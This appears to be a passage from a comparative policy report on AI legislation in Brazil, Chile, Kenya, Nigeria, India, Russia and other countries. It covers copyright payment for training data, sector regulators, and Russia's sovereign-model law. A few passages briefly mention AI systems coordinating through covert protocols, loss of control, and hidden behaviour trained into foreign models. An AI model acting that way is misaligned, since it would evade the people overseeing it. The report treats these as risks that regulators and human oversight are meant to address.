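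On 19 November the bill was still awaiting a vote in the Chamber and was among the government's year-end priorities, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026). JOTA's political forecast, *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026), predicted that the subject would return in Lula's next term. The bill can survive until then because the Chamber's rules, which shelve most unfinished bills when a legislature ends, exempt those that came from the Senate. But the special committee ceases to exist at that point, so a new committee and perhaps a new rapporteur would take over.

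### Who should pay for training data

The bill goes beyond European law most clearly on copyright. EU law lets copyright owners opt out but gives them no right to payment. Under Brazil's bill, a commercial developer would have to disclose which protected works it used, pay the owners, and respect any owner's refusal. Owners could negotiate alone or through collective bodies, and the price would depend partly on the developer's size. Research institutes, libraries, museums and schools could mine works without paying if they had no commercial purpose.

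Artists, publishers and news organisations support the payment rule. They argue that developers used their work without asking to build commercial products that now compete with them. For example, someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a newspaper's investigation may not visit the newspaper's site. Brazil's 1998 copyright law has no general exception for text and data mining, so rights holders believe that developers already need permission and that the bill would only organise the payments. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo made this argument when it sued OpenAI in 2025.

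Developers reply that training extracts statistical patterns from text and does not republish it. Training uses billions of documents, and there is no agreed way to calculate what one song or article contributed. Developers also warn that companies would train elsewhere or leave out Brazilian material, leaving Brazilians with models that are worse at answering questions about their country. Local start-ups object more narrowly that they could not afford the licences, while Google could.

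The warning about training abroad has less force for frontier models, because their developers already train them abroad. The duty's reach depends on whether it covers every model sold in Brazil or only those trained there. A rule limited to training in Brazil would burden Brazilian firms and miss the companies that use the most data. A rule tied to sales would reach foreign developers, but Brazil would have to find out what was in their training sets, which most of them keep secret. The disclosure duty is therefore as important to copyright owners as the right to payment. The start-ups' complaint is stronger, though the bill partly addresses it by linking the price to the developer's size.

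Congress had not settled the dispute when its advisory council on communication debated it on 3 August 2026. Experts and government representatives there wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Both sides could accept that goal, but it leaves open who pays. In November the bill still required payment, as Caldero (2026) noted in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*.

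### Binding rules that did not need Congress

Brazil's courts and electoral authorities have regulated AI in the meantime. The National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution applies the bill's approach to the judiciary. Courts may not use systems that rule out human review, predict whether someone will commit a crime from personality traits, or rank people by their social situation to judge how plausible their claims are. Systems that weigh evidence or suggest how the law applies to the facts count as high-risk, and courts must assess their impact and monitor them. Judges may use commercial language models for support, but they remain responsible for every decision and may not enter confidential case material into services that lack adequate protection. If a judge drafts a ruling with generative AI, the court's internal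 system must record this, but the judge need not mention it in the ruling.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs elections and writes the rules for campaigns. In 2024 it banned deepfakes in campaign material and required labels on other AI-generated content. Resolution 23.755, adopted for the 2026 elections, added a blackout period. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, campaigns could not circulate new AI-generated material showing candidates or imitating their voices, even with a label. The court also barred AI providers from recommending candidates to voters, even when asked.

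That last rule applies directly to companies such as OpenAI and Google, so Brazil put a binding duty on foreign AI providers in 2026 without an AI law. But the duty covers only one kind of answer from their models. A provider can meet it with a filter, and the rule does not require anyone to examine what a model can do.

Other regulators have acted within their own fields. TozziniFreire lists a resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine, in force since 26 August 2026, that leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to doctors and forbids AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. The telecoms agency has made eight principles, including non-discrimination and transparency, binding on operators that use AI. The ANPD is supervising three companies' products in a test environment until the end of December. These bodies could move quickly because each already had authority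 over a particular group and did not need a majority in Congress. Because their authority is limited to those groups, none of them can write general rules for model developers.

### Chile: a European text and a change of government

Gabriel Boric's government sent Chile's AI bill to Congress in May 2024. Its message to legislators cited the EU AI Act, and the bill clearly borrows from that law. The bill has four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. Banned practices include social scoring, untargeted scraping of faces, and emotion recognition at work and school. Providers of high-risk systems would have much the same duties as in the EU.

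Chile's drafters adapted the enforcement so that companies would classify their own systems without prior approval, and the data protection agency created by a 2024 law would supervise them and impose fines. The fines are fixed amounts in Chile's inflation-linked tax unit, not shares of turnover, so they would weigh far more heavily on a local company than on a foreign developer. The main duties depend on a system's purpose, and the bill has no compute threshold.

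Chile's government took the opposite position from Brazil's Senate on training data. The original text of its bill allowed companies to analyse lawfully published works without permission or payment, provided that this did not disguise ordinary exploitation of the works. Musicians' and authors' organisations objected. At the hearings in Congress, business and technology associations argued that Chile was importing a costly European model into a small market before Europe had tested it. The EU has since delayed its own high-risk rules, which strengthens their criticism.

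Chile's lower house nevertheless sent a version of the bill to the Senate in 2025. José Antonio Kast, who took office as president on 11 March 2026, had campaigned on cutting regulation and public spending. The bill fits poorly with that programme because it adds duties for companies and work for a new agency. His government could let it stall without openly opposing it, because the president decides which bills Congress must treat as urgent, and a bill without that status can wait for years.

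### Kenya and Nigeria: new supervisors and annual assessments

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would create an AI Commissioner to supervise a risk-based regime and would have accredited auditors check systems. Kenya already has a data protection commissioner, so the two offices would have to divide cases such as a lender's use of personal data in automated credit scoring. A separate AI office could build expertise that a data protection office lacks, but it would compete with that office for money and staff.

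Private auditors would help make up for the shortage of public engineers. The state would approve them and check their work, which is cheaper than inspecting every system itself. Vietnam similarly uses accredited bodies for the systems on its certification list. The arrangement works only if there are enough qualified auditors and they do not depend too heavily on the companies they audit. It suits a Kenyan bank's credit software much better than a frontier model, because an auditor in Nairobi could not inspect the model's training data or unreleased versions without the developer's help.

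Nigeria's proposed AI rules are part of the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which also covers electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services. Providers of high-risk AI would have to submit an annual impact assessment covering the system's risks, the steps taken to reduce them and its performance. Regulators could demand information and suspend unsafe systems. The maximum penalty would be ₦10 million, roughly $7,000, or 2% of the provider's annual gross revenue from Nigeria. The fixed sum is too small to deter an international company. The percentage could deter one, but regulators would need to know how much the company earns in Nigeria to apply it.

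A yearly report suits products that change after launch better than a single check before release does, but it would mostly describe harms that have already appeared in use. The bill would not require a foreign laboratory to show that a new model is safe before Nigerians can use it.

### Why none of the bills is law

Industry pressure is the most obvious explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from Brazil, where companies changed the bill but did not stop the Senate from passing it. Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill in December 2024. The Senate's concessions closely followed their complaints, and it then passed the bill unanimously. Business opinion is also divided. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, began its study of the bill by noting that the lack of specific rules creates legal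 uncertainty. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a business newspaper, published the opposite concern in May, that the bill could undermine the predictability it is meant to provide.

Like the AI bill, Brazil's digital markets bill drew on a European law, would regulate the largest technology companies, and went before the same Congress in the same election year. Fleck and Martins describe a campaign against it that included a study commissioned by Google and branded articles from an industry association. The Chamber passed it anyway, and Motta celebrated the result on 3 December, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Lobbying by large technology companies therefore cannot by itself explain why the AI bill has stalled.

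Several differences between the two bills help explain the outcome. The digital markets bill came from the government, so it avoided the kind of constitutional defect found in the AI bill. Its rapporteur presented a report in July, while in June Motta was still waiting for Ribeiro's report on the AI bill. One of the digital markets bill's tests for inclusion is annual revenue above R$5 billion in Brazil, which excludes most Brazilian companies. The AI bill would affect hospitals, banks, employers and schools, and it also involves the copyright dispute. It has more opponents, who want different changes.

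Fear of losing investment is harder to test. Companies also used this argument against the digital markets bill, and João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policies, answered that more competition would encourage innovation. Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that Ribeiro wanted Congress to prioritise tax incentives for data centres but refused to put them in the AI bill. Legislators want the investment, but that does not show that they held the bill back to get it. Kazakhstan's parliament listed attracting investment among the purposes of its AI law, so the same concern can also be a reason to legislate.

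The evidence is clearest for constitutional and electoral obstacles, though only for 2026. TozziniFreire attributes the missed dates in Brazil to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. The calendar explains why a bill that was not ready in June had to wait until November, but the disagreements better explain why it was still not ready 18 months after the Senate vote. In Chile, an election replaced the government that wrote the bill.

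The delays in Kenya and Nigeria have been shorter. Kenya's bill dates only from this year. Kenya's constitution requires public participation in law-making, which courts enforce. It also allows only the National Assembly to originate bills on taxes and public spending, which could cause trouble for any Senate bill that sets up a new office. Kenya holds elections in August 2027. Nigeria holds them early that year, and its current National Assembly's term ends in June, after which supporters would have to revive an unfinished bill. Nigeria's AI rules are also part of a general bill on the digital economy, so they must wait for agreement on everything else in it.

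All four countries have two legislative chambers and competitive elections, so a bill's supporters must keep a coalition together for years. Vietnam's one-party assembly voted two months after its October draft. Peru's elected Congress is often divided, and although it passed a law in 2023, that law was a short statute of principles that left the detailed rules to a government decree. Seven countries are too few to isolate the effect of political institutions, but Peru's example suggests that a divided legislature can agree on AI more easily if it leaves the difficult provisions to another body.

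## The case for relying on existing law: India and the critics of European rules

In November 2025, India's government made the fullest official case against a general AI law. Less than a year later, its IT minister said the risks of AI had grown enough to justify one. This change of position doesn't settle the argument, which rests on costs as well as risks. Critics of European regulation make the same argument for other poorer countries.

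### Why a poorer country might wait

Most harm done with AI is already illegal. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account commits fraud, and a company that exaggerates what its medical software can do breaks consumer law. General statutes apply whatever tool someone uses, and judges have experience with them. A separate AI law would require a definition of AI and a new regulator, and would lead to years of litigation over where it overlaps with the old rules.

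A new law can also burden local companies more than foreign ones. Suppose that documenting and certifying a product costs $200,000. That would be a negligible expense for Google, but a fifth of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in $1 million a year. If enough start-ups give up, local hospitals and banks will buy from Google instead.

Delay may do the most harm. In a district with no radiologist, the alternative to an imperfect program for reading X-rays is no reading at all, whereas patients in Berlin have a specialist. A rule that keeps the program out of both places therefore does more harm in the district. Nobody records the tumours that doctors missed because a tool arrived two years late, so legislators see the harm AI causes more easily than the harm from its absence.

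This reasoning assumes that the program works on local patients. Software tested mainly on Europeans may perform worse in rural India, where patients can rarely get a second opinion. A poor country can therefore lose more than a rich one by keeping out a good tool, but also by letting in a bad one.

### India's guidelines

A committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set out the Indian position in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The committee's central choice was to have sector regulators govern the uses of AI and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". Based on its assessment of the risks, it concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage".

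The committee reviewed foreign regimes, including the EU's AI Act and Brazil's bill, and chose not to recommend a similar law. India's position therefore counts as resistance, not just the absence of a law, though the committee left room for change. The committee's long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks, and it expects regulators to make some voluntary measures compulsory as the industry matures. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government repeated the "not at this stage" position to the upper house of parliament on 19 December 2025.

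In March 2024 MeitY told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indians, but dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups and investors protested. The guidelines now advise regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they are necessary.

The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report for India's central bank. They are trust; putting people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; making systems understandable; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The preference for innovation applies only when other things are equal, so a regulator with evidence of serious harm can still act. But under this preference, people who want a new rule have to prove that India needs it.

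Three bodies would support the existing regulators. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and India's existing AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Enforcement would stay with ministries and sector regulators. By April 2026 the government had formed a coordinating body under a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group was about to call for a unified legal framework covering developers of large language models.

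Anything beyond existing law is voluntary. The committee asks companies to adopt codes and standards, publish reports on the risks of their systems and give users a way to complain. In return, it suggests offering them technical help, official ratings and access to supervised test environments. It also counts on pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings. These incentives should work best on companies that want something from the Indian government, such as start-ups that need subsidised computing or an official certificate to win customers. They should have less effect on frontier developers, which need neither.

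The proposed incident database follows the same approach. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report harm caused by AI to a national system linked to smaller databases run by sector regulators. Reports would be confidential and would not expose the reporter to penalties. Aviation authorities have long used similar schemes because pilots report near misses more readily if they do not fear punishment. The committee wants the data so India can base its risk categories on harm that has occurred there.

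Aviation, however, also has investigators who can compel evidence after a crash. A purely voluntary database would cover only the companies willing to report, and a low count could mean few incidents or little reporting. The laws and bills in Vietnam and Brazil instead make reporting serious incidents compulsory.

### Building legal requirements into software

India hopes to keep compliance cheap by automating some of the regulator's work. The principal scientific adviser's office explained this "techno-legal" approach in a white paper on 23 January 2026. The paper combines basic legal safeguards, sector rules and technical controls, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. Bansal (2026) reported in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* that it proposes no standalone AI law and argues that governance must operate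 inside AI systems. The law firm AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"* lists automated checks and audit trails among the white paper's main tools.

A techno-legal control stops a company from opening medical records without permission, whereas an ordinary law forbids their use and punishes the company if a regulator finds out. The guidelines illustrate this with the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a consent system that Indian financial firms use to share customer data. Suppose a company wants to train a diagnostic model on hospital scans through a version of DEPA adapted for AI training. Each patient's consent generates a digital token that records who may use the scan and for what purpose. The system checks the token before it allows the scan to be used for training, applies techniques that hide the patient's identity,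 and logs the use for auditors.

The committee acknowledges that such privacy techniques can make a model perform worse, and that controls on training data do little to control how people use the finished model. The approach also depends on developers getting their data through the system, so it would not cover a model trained in California on text collected from the web.

### What Indian law already requires

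India does have binding rules that apply to AI. The most specific came in February 2026, when MeitY amended its rules for online intermediaries to cover synthetic media. They apply to audio, images and video that seem real and depict a person or event, but exempt routine editing. A service that generates such content must label it, embed data identifying its origin where technically feasible, and try to block illegal material such as child sexual abuse imagery. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic uploads and check the declarations with technical tools.

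The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content. Platforms now have three hours to comply with a court or government order, down from 36, and two hours to act on a complaint about intimate images. These deadlines help victims, since a fake video can spread widely in a day. Digital rights groups objected that a three-hour deadline leaves little time for human judgment and pushes platforms to delete lawful posts automatically.

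A platform that ignores the rules risks losing the immunity that section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives it for what users post. This threat is weaker against AI developers, who may have no such immunity to lose. Section 79 protects services that do not select or modify what they transmit, and the guidelines committee doubted that it covers many systems that generate content. Other laws may still make these developers liable.

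India's rules on cyber incidents apply more broadly. Since 2022, companies, data centres and government bodies have had to report listed incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours of noticing them. They must also keep system logs for 180 days. The list includes attacks on AI systems. It has no separate category for attacks carried out with AI, but the duty to report depends on what happened, not on the attacker's tools. If an AI agent breaks into a bank's servers, the bank must report it within six hours of noticing, as it would if a person had broken in.

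This helps the rule keep working when technology changes, as supporters of existing law would expect. But the duty to report falls on the victim. A foreign developer that finds someone using its model to plan an attack on an Indian bank has no specific duty under these rules to warn CERT-In, unless the incident affects its own systems. CERT-In could therefore receive ten reports of break-ins without learning that the attackers all used the same model.

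Other parts of the existing framework are less complete than the guidelines suggest. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) presents the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 as one of the two main statutes for companies using AI, but the government issued the rules for applying it only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most duties. The committee itself found it unclear how AI developers and deployers fit the categories in the Information Technology Act of 2000. The committee also asked for a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI could reveal a foetus's sex from medical scans.

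Discrimination in hiring is a more serious gap. The guidelines list four statutes that could apply. These protect disabled people, transgender people, and members of disadvantaged castes and tribes, and regulate wages. India has no general law against religious discrimination by private employers. If a company's software rejected Muslim applicants, the listed statutes would offer them little help.

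Regulators can fill such gaps within their own sectors. The central bank's lending rules already require transparency and consent in automated decisions, and the telecoms regulator published draft AI guidelines on 30 October 2026 (Rai 2026, *TRAI & AI*). Borrowers have more protection than job applicants because no comparable regulator supervises hiring.

### The evidence on the cost of European rules

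Ayesha Bhatti makes a broader case against copying Europe in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published in January 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Bhatti calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" because the EU uses access to its market to make other countries adopt laws they had no part in writing. Bhatti argues that poorer countries should write their own flexible rules rather than copy the EU's wholesale, and should cooperate within their regions. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose disclosed supporters have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from lighter regulation, so the evidence needs careful checking, though their funding doesn't make it wrong.

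Most of that evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not AI rules. One study that Bhatti cites found that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less than comparable American firms, and raised the cost of data by 20% on average. Another found that profits fell by 8.1%, most sharply at small companies. These findings support the claim that compliance costs hurt small firms more. But they come from Europe, and a Kenyan or Indian firm under a copied law could pay more or less, depending on how strictly its government enforces the law.

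Bhatti's figures for poorer countries are weaker. An earlier ITIF study estimated that restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, South Africa's data protection law came into force in 2020, and Indonesia passed its own in 2022. The estimates may reflect the effects of earlier restrictions, but they can't measure the cost of copying the GDPR.

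The evidence on state capacity is more persuasive. In its strategic plan, Kenya's data protection authority reported a resource gap of 76%. In 2022 Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers and imposed no fines, so companies had to file paperwork while citizens saw little enforcement. Brazil's law created demand for privacy software, but by 2021 the market had 17 Western suppliers and only four Brazilian ones. A government that copies an AI law without paying for inspectors could also end up with paperwork and little enforcement.

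Another of Bhatti's findings supports aligning with EU rules. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it judges adequate, and one study associates that status with up to 14% more digital trade. Bhatti objects that few poorer countries have received it despite copying the GDPR. The objection is fair, but the prospect of more trade also explains why a government might copy the rules. The AI Act has no equivalent system. A Kenyan company must meet the Act's requirements to sell a covered product in Europe regardless of Kenyan law, so Kenya's parliament has less reason to copy the Act for the sake of trade.

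The GDPR's costs also don't carry over directly to AI laws. The GDPR covers nearly every business that holds personal data, while the AI Act and Vietnam's law place their heaviest duties on a limited set of systems. Bhatti's argument is strongest against a broad duty such as Kazakhstan's, which applies to all AI systems.

### What voluntary rules leave out

The main reply to India and Bhatti is that voluntary rules give an injured person nothing to enforce. India's government concedes much of this in its official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which says that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that users often have no effective way to complain. If an employer promises to audit its hiring software for bias and then doesn't, a rejected applicant can't force it to.

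Existing law works much better when victims can see what happened to them. A woman who finds a fake sexual video of herself knows that someone has wronged her and can demand its removal. A job applicant rejected by software may not know that AI was involved, and would struggle to prove discrimination without seeing how the system ranked other people. Brazil's proposed right to an explanation and Vietnam's no-fault compensation, both for high-risk systems, are meant to address such problems of proof.

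India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases, and the delays weaken existing law as much as they would weaken the new right that defenders of India's approach can dismiss as worth little. The guidelines committee made "timely and consistent enforcement" a condition of relying on existing law, and India has yet to meet it. The committee's own plan isn't entirely voluntary, since it also recommended making complaint procedures compulsory.

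### South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia

ITIF names South Africa alongside India as a country that has avoided rules like the AI Act. In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy within weeks of publishing it. He withdrew it because its reference list contained sources that did not exist, not to avoid such rules. Malatsi said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

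South Africa's draft had proposed several new institutions, including an AI regulatory authority, so the government was not committed to leaving AI to existing bodies. The draft's withdrawal left the country relying on general laws by accident. Its data protection act does give people some protection against important decisions made entirely by automated means.

Indonesia and Malaysia entered 2026 relying on guidance while preparing binding rules. Indonesia's communications ministry had issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023 and was working on two presidential regulations, one for a national AI roadmap and one on ethics. Malaysia had published voluntary guidelines in 2024, and its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, planned to bring an AI governance bill to parliament in 2026.

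In January 2026 both countries also used their existing general powers over online services to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. They restored access after the company promised safeguards. A state without an AI law can therefore put pressure on a foreign developer if it is willing to cut off the product. But the two governments acted only after the images had spread, and blocking a model that local hospitals and banks depend on would be far more disruptive.

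### Catastrophic risk and India's plans for a law

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list loss of control among six main types of risk and warn that advanced systems might coordinate with each other through covert protocols. Their national security category includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. The list does not mention help with biological or chemical weapons.

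The committee's main safeguard is human approval. It recommends putting people "at critical decision points", where appropriate, so that they can review or override an AI system's output before it causes harm. For systems that act too fast for a person to follow, as in high-speed trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers. It also says critical sectors should test and monitor their systems and keep audit trails. An electricity company following this advice might let an AI agent propose shutting down part of the grid but require an engineer to approve the order.

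That would be a useful protection against an agent's mistakes, but it has no legal force unless a regulator makes it a binding rule for its sector, and the guidelines do not define which decisions are critical. The safeguard also depends on the deployer, in this case the electricity company. It would not stop a criminal from running a model without an approval step, and it does not require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

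India's reliance on evidence of past harm is an even bigger obstacle. The committee wants risk categories based on recorded incidents and advises regulators to prioritize "real and present harm". This makes sense for faulty credit scoring, where early cases can guide later rules. It works badly for an attack that could kill thousands of people, because the first recorded incident might be the disaster the rules were supposed to prevent.

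Indian officials have begun to accept that existing law may not be enough. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI but that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety and deepfakes, but still called for a "techno-legal solution", saying legislation alone could not govern AI (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Two weeks later he said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026).

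Vaishnaw did not set out draft duties, and supporters of legislation disagree about what it should contain. The governance group's plan, as Aryan described it, would cover model developers. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues for borrowing the EU's risk-based design, learning from Europe's mistakes and holding the state to the same standard as business. Holding the state to that standard would go beyond the synthetic media rules, which restrict platforms and their users but not the government's own use of AI.

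The consultation paper is now late. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to progress in the most capable models. The delay is holding up the plan to replace the guidelines, which had left the underlying technology unregulated.

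## National models under state control: Russia and Iran under sanctions

India could put off a law on frontier models partly because its companies can still buy access to them. Most Russian and Iranian companies cannot do so openly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in either country, and American export controls keep out the best AI chips. The Russian and Iranian governments both want models that domestic institutions can run without foreign help. Russia made this policy law in July 2026, while Iran's parliament has been deciding which body should lead the effort.

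### The case for a home-grown model

Vladimir Putin explained Russia's reasoning on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a conference held by the state-controlled bank Sber. According to Коммерсантъ's *Путин* (2026), he said Russia must not let someone abroad be able to press a button and make everything stop working. He recalled that foreign partners had left and put Russian companies in difficulty. He thought it no less dangerous that a foreign supplier might covertly use its software for its own purposes. He also argued that a model trained on foreign values quietly conveys them to millions of people, and he asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that models could learn Russian values.

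The fear of a sudden cut-off became easier to justify in June, when Washington restricted Mythos and Fable and customers in allied countries lost access too. Governments already under sanctions have even less reason than those allies to rely on American models.

A company can protect itself from a foreign developer cutting off access without using a Russian model, by downloading an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen and running it on its own servers. It would still depend on Alibaba for new versions, and it would struggle to find out whether Alibaba had trained hidden behaviour into the model. These are stronger reasons to build everything domestically than the risk of being cut off.

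Putin is partly right about values, because a model picks up attitudes from its training text and from the people who tune it. But a model tuned to values the Russian state approves would influence its users in the same unnoticed way.

In the same speech, Putin recalled saying about ten years ago that the leader in AI would rule the world. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, he now thinks that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. This view is convenient for a country well behind the frontier, but it also fits a policy that puts control ahead of capability.

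### How a general AI law became a support law

Until 2026 Russia regulated AI lightly. A 2020 statute let companies test driverless cars and other new technology under exemptions from ordinary rules, and Sber, Yandex and others signed a voluntary code of ethics in 2021. On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on a much stricter general AI law.

*Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed duties on developers, operators, owners and users. State information systems and critical infrastructure could have used only models from a register of "trusted" ones. Infrastructure operators would have had to name a person responsible for the safe use of AI, keep a log of incidents, and immediately disconnect any system that threatened to cause harm. In cases chosen by the government, citizens could have refused AI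 and asked for service from a human instead.

Companies objected that the law would raise their costs, delay new products and drive development abroad, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*. They complained in particular about the draft's "sovereign" and "national" models, which developers would have had to train in Russia, on Russian data, under the guidance of Russian citizens and companies. No existing model met all the conditions for sovereignty, because every Russian developer used foreign components and open datasets.

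According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews bills that affect private law, found that parts of the draft AI law contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The draft would have protected any sufficiently original work, whether a person or an automated system had made it. Russia's Civil Code defines an author as the person whose creative work produced the result, so a law on technology would have changed one of the code's basic concepts.

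The government gave way in stages. By May it had agreed to let developers train on any available data, although National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the bill still included trusted models. In June it cut the bill from 21 articles to 13, dropped the trusted category, and replaced "state regulation" in the title with "supporting the development" of AI. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, said businesses would remain free to choose their technology. Many Russian services run on foreign open models such as DeepSeek, so a ban would have shut down working products.

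| Subject | March 2026 draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Foundation models with at least one billion parameters |
| State systems and critical infrastructure | Only models on the trusted register | The government may reserve some uses for sovereign and national models |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory in advertising; services with over 100,000 daily Russian users must add missing labels or delete the content | Optional for users; platforms with over 500,000 daily Russian users must offer the option |
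| Automated decisions | Notice to the citizen; human service on request in some cases | No equivalent |
| Incidents in critical infrastructure | Incident log and immediate disconnection | No equivalent |
| Training on copyrighted works | Lawful for AI developers generally | Lawful for sovereign and national models |
| Liability for harm | Detailed division among those involved | No special rules |

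After the rewrite, the bill moved quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) dates the bill's introduction in the State Duma, the lower house, to 25 June. Deputies passed it on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Putin then signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The general provisions of the law, No. 243-FZ, took effect on 1 September 2026, but the parts that matter most to companies start on 1 March 2027.

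*Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), published in the government's own newspaper, Российская газета, describes the law as a framework that sets out only general concepts and principles and leaves questions such as who is liable for harm until later. Russia's government persuaded its critics partly by postponing the provisions they disliked. *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a legal analysis published by the Association of European Businesses, notes that work continues on other federal laws about the safe use of AI, so some of the March provisions could return.

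### Which models count as sovereign or national

The law covers large foundation models, which it defines as programs that learn from data, perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above that of people, serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks, and have at least one billion parameters. The models that the European and Californian thresholds target are far larger. Denuo points out that Russian businesses already use models with three billion or more parameters, so the size requirement excludes few commercial language models. The performance requirement could exclude some, but the definition includes no way to measure this.

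Russia's law covers foundation models, so it leaves out most of what Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru regulate. It does not apply to software that only scores borrowers or recognises faces, no matter how much harm that software does.

Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions that sovereign and national models share:

- The developer must be a Russian legal entity in which Russian public bodies, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality, control more than 50% of the votes. A foreign partner can therefore hold a large minority stake.
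- The developer must answer users' requests and store data in data centres in Russia that belong to a Russian entity.
- The model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A national model can include foreign components, even another company's model, if they have an open-source licence, but the Russian developer must determine the model's essential characteristics, which the government will list. For a sovereign model, the developer must also control every stage of the work and be able to reproduce the entire process, including the training and the model's initial weights.

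Yandex, Russia's largest search company, started training its Alice AI model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, according to company documentation quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). This took roughly a tenth of the time needed to train from random weights. Yandex can repeat its own part of the training but not Alibaba's, so the model could be national but not sovereign.

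Sber's GigaChat is the model most likely to qualify as sovereign. Its developers say that China's DeepSeek V3 inspired it, but borrowing the design doesn't require using DeepSeek's trained weights. Meduza cites a market source who puts Sber's model in the sovereign category and Yandex's in the national one. Tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, reported by bne IntelliNews, found that models from the bank T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the retailer Wildberries also build on Qwen. Without the national category, the law might have benefited only one company.

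The category also weakens Putin's argument. A national model built on Qwen protects its users from a foreign shutdown, but it could carry over hidden behaviour or unwelcome attitudes from Alibaba's training. Further training can change much of this, but a developer would struggle to prove that none of it remained.

### What the status is worth

*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) reports that developers of sovereign and national models can receive financial, property, guarantee and information support. The government will decide how much. Even modest sums could matter because private money is scarce. Venture investment in Russian AI totalled $70.7 million in 2025, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026).

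The law also lets these developers train on copyrighted works without infringing the owners' rights. They must have obtained a copy lawfully, or the work must be publicly available without technical barriers, so bypassing a newspaper's paywall would not qualify. Denuo expects the use to be free because the law does not mention payment. Brazil's Senate, by contrast, chose to require commercial developers to pay. Personal data in the same texts remain subject to Russia's data protection law.

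Under rules proposed in November, officials would grant a special status to a model only after experts had examined it. If the copyright exception is limited to models with that status, a developer would have to train a model before knowing whether the exception covers it. A large company with good government contacts could accept that risk more easily than a start-up.

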